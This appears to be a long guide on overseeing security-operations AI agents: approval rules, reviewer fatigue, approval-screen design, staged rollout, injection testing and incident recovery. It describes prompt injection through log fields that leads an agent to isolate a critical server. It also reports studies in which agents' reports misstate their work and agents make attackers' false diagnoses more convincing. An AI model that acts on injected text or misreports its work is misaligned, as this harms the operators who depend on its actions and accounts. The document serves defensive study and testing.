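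The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. They advise organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require prior approval for high-impact ones. Their examples of serious errors include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

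The agencies don't define "high impact", so each organisation has to decide which actions qualify. They also recommend that an agent stop and escalate by default when it is uncertain. That works well for a purchasing agent, but if a SOC agent stops during an intrusion, the intruder can continue. A temporary action is often a safer default for a SOC.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Several agents may catch one agent's random error. They offer less protection against a forged log, because agents that read the same false evidence are likely to reach the same wrong conclusion.

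The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber defence calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", but it also allows autonomous actions that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. These recommendations seem to conflict, because isolating a laptop changes the state of a system but can also meet all three conditions for autonomous action. They are consistent only if approving a defined class of actions in advance counts as human approval, which is how the distributor reads them.

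In its more general *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST asks organisations to define and document how people oversee an AI system, but leaves them to choose which actions need approval. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for language models. It traces the problem to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and recommends that a person approve high-impact actions. All this guidance is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

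### What the EU AI Act would require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, recognise the danger of relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

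A standing permission, together with a supervisor who can really intervene, might satisfy this duty, which doesn't generally require someone to approve each action. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face, and generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

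Many SOC agents will probably fall outside the high-risk class. The Act's list covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but its recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. The distributor's agent can't rely on that exclusion because it also handles freight, but holding an ordinary company's parcels isn't on the list either. The agent's work on staff accounts may be more likely to make it high-risk. If managers started using its findings to evaluate employees' behaviour, the rules for AI in employment could apply, so the distributor would need legal advice before making that change.

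### What a valid authorisation states

An authorisation has to state the action, the target, the duration and the approver. An instruction such as "Contain the incident" omits all four, so an agent could use it to justify almost any action.

An approval request should identify its target in a way that matches only one system. If the warehouse has two computers called "WH2-LABEL", the request should include the serial number. If the agent changes the target after approval, it needs a new approval.

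The duration covers both how long the approval stays usable and how long the action lasts. An approval given at 3:25 shouldn't still work at noon, when the situation may be different. If nobody answers, the request should expire and go to the next person on call. If silence counted as consent, an attacker could get an action approved just by triggering the request while the approver was asleep.

The approver has to be a named person with authority over the target, and the approval must arrive through a channel that outsiders can't write to. Attackers already plant fake administrator approvals in logs. The joint guidance recommends cryptographic signatures for authorised commands. An approval service could sign the four details, and the system that carries out the action would then refuse any request without a matching signature.

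Agent-Lock's request form has no field for the duration or the approver. Its change-control records fill part of that gap by listing who approved a change, what it covers and when it may happen.

A standing permission needs the same details, except that it covers a class of targets instead of a single one. For example, the distributor's head of security might allow the agent to isolate up to five office computers an hour, for up to four hours each, until 31 March 2027. Because the permission expires, someone has to look at the results before renewing it.

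In the carrier's case, the agent can't block a supplier's address, so at 3:22 it pages the on-call logistics manager and a security analyst and proposes blocking the carrier's address until 5:00. Because the request has to state an exact target, the analyst notices that the attack uses only the login page of the order-tracking site. The manager approves a narrower block on that page, and the analyst applies it at 3:31 with their own credentials. Pickup confirmations can still arrive, but an intruder at the carrier might have forged them, so the warehouse staff phone the carrier before loading anything.

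## Making human review catch wrong actions

The distributor's case for approval assumed that a reviewer would stop 80% of the agent's wrong actions. Most studies of people who approve agents' requests have found lower rates, some far lower. Reviewers miss mistakes because they get too many requests, trust a machine that is usually right, work under time pressure and rely on the agent's own summary. Fewer and better requests can help, but the distributor still has to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, because careless approvals look the same in the log as careful ones.

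### Too many requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to check requests less carefully as they pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent and decided whether to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

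A SOC could do better than these testers, who weren't working on their own projects and so had little to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, who may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approvals with its own automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

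In everyday use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to refuse when a decision seems worth their attention.

Some people turn approval off to avoid the interruptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

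Sending fewer requests doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18 but let through 60% of these actions, mostly by approving them when asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

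Yan's participants may have wanted some of the extra actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. The result is still a reason for caution about policies that send every hard case to a person.

Repeated approvals are also poor evidence that a class of actions is safe. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the distributor's software offered to "always allow" an action after ten approvals, a tired analyst could accidentally create a standing permission.

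### Trust and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The most relevant experiment is in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft's study of its own product. In the experiment, 167 security analysts each judged 25 reported emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group did not. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, one marking a malicious email as harmless and one marking a harmless email as malicious.

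| Planted verdict | Analysts who saw it and missed the mistake | Control analysts who misjudged the same kind of email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious email called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email called malicious | 54% | 48% |

The difference in the first row is large and unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it arises because the control group was more willing to call any email malicious, and so missed fewer attacks. That group also called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the agent's verdicts.

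The difference in the second row could easily be chance, and Bono may be right that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. For an agent that isolates computers or disables accounts, accepting a wrong "malicious" verdict is the error that leads to a wrong mitigation. Analysts who never saw the agent's opinion did almost as badly, so reviewers need better evidence, and telling them to trust the agent less wouldn't solve the problem.

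Bono also argues that analysts gain little from checking emails the agent has called harmless, since they usually agree with it. But they caught 54% of the wrong verdicts. By the distributor's earlier figures, a wrongly closed alert costs $50,000 and a review costs $20, so checking at that catch rate saves money if at least one closure in about 1,350 is wrong.

The 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. One SOC manager described people who find that the tool works, skip a review because it is easier, and keep skipping until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Many practitioners wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Bono's second row suggests that this approach is safer for triage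 than for mitigation, where an unchecked false alarm can stop a warehouse from operating.

Warnings help only a little. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks using assistants that an attacker had compromised. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. A constant reminder raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall. The interrupting alert also appeared only when the output was suspicious, which a real system would first have to detect.

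Expertise has mixed effects. Technical professionals in Li and colleagues' study noticed slightly less than other participants, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy had about 61% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The distributor can't assume that its senior analysts will always catch wrong actions.

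The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that requires a written reason for refusing but only one click for approving therefore pushes reviewers towards approval.

There is less evidence on time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't change that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed named heavy workloads and fatigue as reasons for accepting a model's answer, though interviews can't measure how often that happens.

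### Reliance on the agent's own account

Most reviewers start with the agent's summary, and many go no further. Injected text can corrupt a summary, but even an uncorrupted one leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Summaries normally leave out routine steps. A more worrying finding for reviewers is that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

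An agent can also make a false explanation more persuasive by adding true details about the system. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, agents often added such details to the attacker's diagnosis. The researchers expect this to help the false repair get past human reviewers, but they didn't test it on people.

Clearer explanations don't necessarily help reviewers catch more wrong actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.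 The groups were small, but a well-written incident report could mislead reviewers in the same way.

Reviewers can also work hard on the wrong checks. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

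In a SOC, the agent's wording can become the official record. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that researchers built inside a working SOC. Analysts reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases. That is good evidence they found it useful, but the study didn't establish how many errors they removed before reusing it.

### What an approval request should show

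An approval request can misdescribe the action under review. The approval service should therefore build the request from data in the organisation's own systems instead of letting the agent write it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a request matters. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and file name look fine, but nobody could tell from the request alone that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

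Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Wrong requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
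| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The effect of the better arrangement is uncertain, because the interval for the adjusted difference includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the wrong requests. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 wrong requests on each of the last two screens.

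The distributor designs its own screen for a request to isolate a label-printing computer. The details are illustrative.

| Part of the request | Where it comes from | What the reviewer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact action and target | The system that will carry out the isolation | Isolate WH2-LABEL, serial number ending 4471, for one hour |
| Original evidence and its provenance | The stored endpoint record | At 2:10 a new program contacted an unknown outside address. An intruder on this computer could have chosen the program's name. |
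| What would count against the action | Fixed checks chosen in advance | The other two label computers ran the same program at 2:10. An approved printer update began at 2:05. |
| Effect on operations | The warehouse system | The shift starts at 5:00. Each hour offline after that delays 200 labels and takes four hours to catch up. |
| How to undo it | The isolation system and the recovery instructions | The on-call analyst can reconnect the computer in ten minutes. |

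The third row shows that the suspected attack is probably the printer update. An agent that had already decided there was an intrusion, or a reviewer at 2:15 in the morning, might not have looked for an update. The security team therefore writes a short list of checks for each type of action. Before isolating a computer, the service looks for approved maintenance and for the same behaviour on similar machines. Before blocking an address, it looks up who owns the address and which customers or suppliers have used it. If a check fails to run, the screen reports it as missing so that nobody mistakes the missing result for a reassuring one.

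Showing reviewers the original evidence also exposes them to the attacker's text. The review screen therefore marks the fields that outsiders can write and displays them as plain text without working links. It also shows which record each claim in the agent's diagnosis came from. In Pasquini and colleagues' example, a reviewer would see that the version number came from the server but the supposed cause came only from a field an outsider had filled in.

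The reviewer sees the agent's diagnosis last, after recording a first impression. Bono's comparison gives some reason to expect this to help with attacks the agent has missed, though nobody in that study saw the evidence before the verdict. The approve and refuse buttons take the same effort to use.

### How many requests a reviewer can handle

Suppose the agent sends 400 requests a day and each needs five minutes of review. Reviewing them all would take about 33 hours, more than four people could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. If one analyst has five hours a day for reviews, each request gets 45 seconds, only slightly longer than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on simple office tasks.

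If the analyst reviews only the 20 most serious requests and spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 3.3 hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument by modeling attention as a limited budget. A reviewer can read each of five requests but is likely to miss a harmful one that follows 300 routine ones. The paper models fatigue and doesn't measure it in people, but Anthropic's experiment suggests the same conclusion.

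The other 380 requests still carry risk, but nobody has time to review each one. The distributor therefore decides in advance, for each type of request, whether to give the agent standing permission or remove its ability to take the action. An analyst then checks a random 5% of the completed actions. At five minutes each, checking 19 actions a day takes about 95 minutes and brings the total daily review time to just under five hours. If 2% of the completed actions were wrong, the sample would include a wrong one about every two and a half days. That is too slow to prevent any particular mistake but quick enough to reveal a bad rule within a week or two.

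Daily totals also hide peaks in the reviewers' workload. If an attack produces 12 serious requests at once and each takes ten minutes to review, a lone reviewer finishes the last one two hours later. An outsider who can trigger alerts could create that queue on purpose and hide the important request near the end. The approval service therefore sorts requests by possible harm and deadline, groups those from the same incident while still listing every target, and calls in another reviewer when the expected wait passes ten minutes.

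### Channels, second reviewers and unanswered requests

The simplest place to ask for approval is the chat window where the agent works, but the agent controls much of what appears there. A separate channel lets the approval service present the request itself. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one engineer's prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack, a workplace messaging service, for a person to review. In a SOC, a messaging channel needs more protection, because an intruder may already control an employee's account and the agent may be able to post messages. The distributor uses an app on the reviewers' phones with its own login, which the agent can't reach. The app doesn't depend on the company network, so reviewers can still log in if a wrong action cuts that network off.

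When the policy requires two approvers, the second has to judge independently. One practitioner in Thurner and colleagues' study described a "four-eyes" rule under which at least two people approve a new playbook before its release. Those reviewers have time to read the playbook, but someone asked to approve an action at 3:00 in the morning may copy a colleague's approval. The distributor's app therefore hides each reviewer's answer until both have replied.

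The second reviewer can also be a program. According to the published totals from Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. The testers caught about 5% of what the checker missed, well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

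A checker built for coding also has limited use against forged evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The checker doesn't see tool outputs either, which protects it from injected text but prevents it from detecting that a log entry contains the wrong address. A similar checker could reliably stop the distributor's agent from deleting logs, but blocking the carrier would look like an ordinary block.

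Sometimes nobody answers a review request. If Anthropic's coding agent reaches its limit of blocked actions with no person to ask, the program ends the run. A SOC can't just stop, so the distributor's service pages the on-call analyst at once, a second person after five minutes and the head of security after 15. Meanwhile, any temporary action the policy allows stays in force. After 20 minutes the request expires, but the case stays open at the top of the queue and the agent can't close it. Anyone who responds later gets a new request built from current records.

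Reviewers should also be able to say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. If an analyst refuses to isolate the label-printing computer, the agent might next propose disabling the account that the computer uses, which would also stop the printing. The app therefore offers "not this action" and "leave this system alone", and the approval service enforces the second choice on later requests.

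### Measuring the catch rate

The distributor can measure how well its reviewers catch wrong actions by mixing known-wrong requests in with the real ones. The security team builds these tests from past cases by changing one thing, such as the target, the source of the evidence or the timing of an approved update. Bono similarly made his planted verdicts by pairing a malicious email with a plausible explanation that it was harmless. The approval service secretly marks each test so that approving it has no effect. Reviewers know that tests occur but not when, and they learn the correct answer afterwards.

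Suppose the reviewers refuse 40 of 50 wrong requests, a catch rate of 80%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. In the warehouse-server example, requiring approval was better than letting the agent act alone at any catch rate above about 45%, so it is better even at the lower limit. If the reviewers caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

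At one test a day among 20 real requests, 50 tests take 50 days. Testing more often would shorten this, but reviewers who expect one request in three to be a test will be more careful than usual. The tests also have to cover nights, weekends, busy periods and the end of long shifts, because performance on quiet afternoons is weak evidence of how reviewers will do at those times.

A reviewer who refused every request would have a catch rate of 100%, so the distributor also uses past cases with known outcomes to measure how often reviewers refuse correct requests. It also records how long each decision takes, and it counts unanswered tests separately because a request can expire without anyone noticing the mistake.

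An average catch rate can hide a weakness that an attacker would use. Suppose 30 of the 50 tests named an obviously wrong target and reviewers caught all of them, while the other 20 used forged evidence and reviewers caught ten. The overall catch rate is 80%, but the rate for forged evidence is 50%, with an interval of about 27% to 73%. The distributor would then run more tests with forged evidence and use that lower rate instead of the average for any alert an outsider can trigger.

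## Testing the agent before it gets authority, and undoing its mistakes

The distributor has measured its reviewers, but it also has to measure the agent on the distributor's own alerts before letting it act, because the published tests used other organisations' data and instructions, and often older models. The distributor therefore grants authority in stages, using evidence from each stage to decide whether to move to the next, and plans in advance how to take that authority back.

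### Five stages of a rollout

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend starting an agent with little access and increasing it gradually. They want evaluation results to determine when to widen or reduce the agent's authority. They don't set thresholds, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the agent back a stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
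| Replay of past incidents | Correct verdict in 90% of 200 cases; no request to act on a forbidden target | Nothing earlier to return to; the team fixes the agent and repeats the replay |
| Running beside analysts without acting | At least 80% of 60 proposed isolations correct; no unexplained missing verdicts | A missed intrusion that nobody can explain |
| Recommending | Reviewers catch enough planted mistakes for the action in question | A catch rate below that level |
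| Reversible actions on low-value assets | 100 isolations in one office, with a complete record and a working way to undo each | More than one wrong isolation in ten, or an action missing from the log |
| Wider authority | Good results each time a standing permission comes up for renewal | A rise in wrong actions |

An action outside the permission limits or a successful injection sends the agent back to replay from any stage.

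In a replay, the agent receives an old alert and searches archived records, while stand-in tools record the actions it requests without carrying them out. The team removes everything written after the alert, because an analyst's closing note would reveal the answer. A replay can't show how the intruder would have reacted if the agent had isolated a machine.

In the next stage, the agent reads live alerts while analysts review the same ones without seeing its verdicts. A third person settles any disagreement, since the analysts can be wrong too. If 54 of the agent's 60 proposed isolations are correct, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 80% to 96%. That is precise enough for office laptops, where acting at once was worthwhile at any accuracy above about 4%, but not for the warehouse server, where the difference between 90% and 95% accuracy changed whether acting at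 once was worthwhile.

Once the agent makes recommendations, analysts see its answer before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the agent is right. This stage mainly tests the reviewers, using the planted requests described earlier.

The agent first isolates computers on its own only in the offices of one building, and each isolation ends after an hour unless an analyst extends it. Each type of action moves through testing separately, so the agent might isolate laptops on its own while its shipment holds are still being tested in replay.

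### What a test set needs

Addington's test of Agent-Lock is a useful model because it mixes real threats, harmless anomalies, injections and forged logs. The distributor needs many more examples of each, drawn from its own systems.

Real threats test whether the agent still does its job, since an agent that never acted would pass every other test. Harmless anomalies include a printer update at night and a payroll provider that mistypes its password. Forged evidence contains false facts, such as a copied address header or a wrong vehicle position, but no instructions. The test set should also include mistakes in the distributor's own records, such as out-of-date inventories, which Addington lists among the tests Agent-Lock still needs.

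The injected text has to be tailored to the agent being tested, so its writer should know the agent's instructions and tools, which fields reach the model, and where each field is cut off. After each failed attempt, the writer should revise the text and try again. The team also needs to run each case without the injected text to see whether the agent would have made the same mistake anyway.

The team scores the agent's actions using Barnes's counts of wrong containments and of actions the agent took before checking trusted evidence. The team hides some test cases from the people who adjust the agent, so they can't tune it to pass those cases.

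### Why a fixed list of known injections misleads

Downloading a list of known injections is much easier than writing new ones, but developers have often trained their models on similar lists, and the listed attacks can't adapt to a particular defence.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections against each defence, shows how testing with a fixed attack distorts results. With no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so even a useless defence would appear to work on that model. Adapted attacks succeeded at non-trivial rates against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack.

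Other researchers have found larger gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success on a fixed benchmark let through as many as 50% of adapted attacks. Against two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, attack success rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adapted ones.

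Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that a failed attack is informative only if safe and unsafe agents would survive it at different rates. Suppose a round of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If the round fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, because 10% of unsafe agents would have survived it, compared with 90% of safe ones. If the round would instead succeed against 85% of safe agents, a failure lowers the odds only to two-thirds of what they were. An attack that fails against every agent provides no evidence.

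The distributor can check this by running its attacks on a copy of the agent with the defences switched off. If they fail there too, the test needs better attacks. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, reports such a case. The automated attacker never received a signal it could learn from, and the researchers did not count its failure as evidence that their defence was robust.

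### What a clean result proves

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. When *p* is small, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
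| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut slightly overestimates the limit for very small tests, giving 30% for ten trials. The earlier figure of about 3,700 trials for a 0.1% limit came from a two-sided interval, which requires more trials to reach the same upper limit.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the 3/*n* rule to conclude that claiming less than 1% damage requires a few hundred runs per condition.

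One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the distributor would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%. If the team changes the agent to fix the failure, it has to start counting again from zero.

The trials also have to be independent, so 30 texts run 100 times each may be worth about 30 trials, not 3,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers' published results count different things, such as repeated attempts at one task or tasks with 30 attempts each. It also notes that nobody can interpret a reported 0% without knowing the number of trials. A buyer should ask the supplier how many trials it ran and how many different attacks it used.

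Adaptive attacks are harder to count because each attempt builds on the last. The distributor therefore treats a whole campaign as one trial, for example 50 revisions by one tester against one field. If 60 separate campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 5% per campaign of that size. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 campaigns, which would be too expensive for most companies, so that limit is realistic only for automated tests with less determined attackers.

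Even a very large test covers only the attacks in it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter that checked the output with ordinary code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate. That limit would apply only to leaked secrets, and the same filter might do nothing to stop an agent from isolating the wrong computer.

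Kaur separates three requirements: enough trials, test inputs that resemble real use, and results that extend beyond the cases tested. The 3/*n* rule covers only the first. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar limits for tasks with several steps, and warns that the main risk is people misusing these limits as unconditional claims of safety. The distributor therefore states each result with its conditions, such as "no wrong isolations in 3,000 varied alerts, using this model, these instructions and last month's log formats".

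### Changes that call for a new test

A test result applies to the whole combination of model, instructions, tools and data. A new model may resist old attacks better but still accept a false diagnosis that the previous model rejected.

In Nakajima's and Shah's tests, rewording the agent's instructions sharply changed how often the same attacks worked.

A new tool can give outsiders another place to write text that the agent reads, or it can combine dangerously with an existing permission. Changes in log format are easier to miss because nobody has changed the agent itself. If an update renames a field, the masking pattern may stop matching it, and any attacker's text in that field will then reach the model.

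The distributor fixes the version of each component and asks its supplier to give notice before changing the model. It then runs the same cases through the old and new versions. *ANI-Gamut* uses this paired design because the informative cases are the ones where only one version fails. Suppose only one version fails in 24 of 400 cases, and in 18 of those it is the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the distributor would keep the old version.

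After a changed agent passes testing, it runs alongside the old one without acting. This lasts two weeks for a new model or a few days for a small change. Addington recommends testing each new rule on archived cases before releasing it, and recording which version of the rules applied to each decision. In an emergency, a team can add a rule immediately if it gives the rule an expiry date and reviews it afterwards.

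### What to do when someone suspects manipulation

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, still lists cleaning up poisoned memory and reconstructing what happened as topics for future research. The steps below therefore rest mainly on general incident-response practice, and no published experiment appears to compare their order with another.

**Suspending the agent's credentials.** The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises disabling the agent's tools or making them read-only, and revoking the credentials its connections use. When the distributor suspects manipulation, it suspends the reading credential too, because it can no longer trust the agent's investigations. It also cancels waiting requests and unused approvals, then makes a test call to confirm that the systems reject it. The analyst on duty needs permission to do all this without first finding a manager.

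**Monitoring should continue by other means.** An attacker may have wanted the agent switched off, so fixed detection rules send alerts straight to analysts, and the distributor calls in extra staff if the queue grows. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, whose output analysts can also compare with the agent's reports.

**Preserving what the agent read and did.** The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) calls for keeping the instructions, the model's raw outputs, the tool calls and the model version. A model may answer differently the next time, so rerunning the case can't replace the original record. The distributor also keeps the agent's saved notes and each setting's value before and after a change.

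The Coalition advises making forensic copies before containment, while the Isle of Man centre wants responders to stop ongoing harm first. The distributor can do both if the agent's records go continuously to storage the agent can't alter, because revoking a credential then destroys no evidence. Clearing the agent's memory does destroy evidence, so the distributor has to copy it first. The Coalition also warns that attackers can target AI tools used in the investigation, and a second model asked to summarise the records would read the same injected text.

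**Analysts reverse the agent's actions in a safe order.** They start with openings that an attacker can still use, such as a new firewall exception or a shipment about to leave for the wrong place. They then restore monitoring and login services, because the rest of the recovery depends on them, followed by ordinary services. They check each action before reversing it, since a manipulated agent may also have isolated computers that really were infected.

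Responders should reopen and review the alerts the agent closed, going back to when the injected text could first have reached it, which may be days before anyone noticed a mistake.

The agencies advise organisations to develop and test these procedures in advance, and the Coalition suggests a discussion exercise every three months. The distributor also practises revoking the credentials and measures how long it takes.

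### The wrongly isolated warehouse server

In this hypothetical example, the server that runs the warehouse software fails on a Saturday, and a technician moves the software to a spare computer called OFFICE-114. Nobody updates the computer inventory, so the isolation tool still treats OFFICE-114 as an ordinary office computer.

Two days earlier, an update renamed the field that holds attempted usernames, and masking stopped working on it. An outsider has been putting a false diagnosis in the usernames of login attempts, claiming that sudden traffic from an office computer is spreading ransomware. At 4:40 on Monday, traffic from OFFICE-114 raises an alert. The agent reads the username, accepts the diagnosis and isolates the computer under its standing permission. When the shift starts at 5:00, no warehouse can print labels.

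| Time | Step | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5:12 | A warehouse manager phones the on-call analyst | The agent's report describes a successful containment |
| 5:15 | The analyst suspends both credentials and cancels waiting requests | The agent could isolate more computers |
| 5:18 | Fixed rules start sending new alerts to two analysts | An intruder may be using the confusion |
| 5:20 | One analyst copies the agent's records and notes, and the memory and logs of OFFICE-114 | Reconnecting the computer will change them |
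| 5:25 | The logistics manager stops two shipments that the agent had rerouted from leaving | They could leave once the warehouse software is back |
| 5:30 | Analysts check OFFICE-114 for an intruder | False evidence doesn't prove that the computer is clean |
| 5:50 | They reconnect it to the domain controller and one warehouse, without internet access | A small step is easier to reverse |
| 6:00 | They reconnect the other two warehouses | The first one is working normally |

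Reconnecting everything at 5:15 would have saved 45 minutes, but it could have given an intruder access to all three warehouses. The two warehouses reconnected at 6:00 are each 200 labels behind and need four hours to catch up.

The analysts then check the agent's other actions since Thursday's update. One of the laptops it isolated does contain malicious software and stays isolated. Both rerouted addresses match the customers' original orders, so the logistics manager releases the shipments.

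The agent also closed 900 alerts in that time. Its preserved inputs show that it read the renamed field in 70 of them, which take almost six hours to review at five minutes each. The distributor repairs the masking and replays the other 830 through an isolated copy of the agent with no saved notes and no access to live systems. Analysts then review every alert whose verdict changes and a sample of the rest. Checking only a random 60 of the 830 wouldn't be enough, because even if all 60 were correct, up to about 40 of the 830 closures could still be wrong under the 3/*n* rule.

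Before the agent returns to service, it gets new credentials and a copy of its notes from before the update. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains why recovery has to go beyond restoring the damaged systems to resetting credentials and shared memory and closing any other route by which the compromise could return. If the agent kept its later notes, it could pick up the false diagnosis again from one that quotes it.

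The agent restarts at the replay stage. The survey *SoK* (2026) recommends turning each incident into regression tests, which a team repeats after every later change. The distributor adds one test for a renamed field and another for an essential system with the wrong label. It also changes the isolation tool to count the computers that connected to the target in the past hour and page a person if there are more than ten. That check would have stopped the isolation of OFFICE-114 even though the inventory was out of date.
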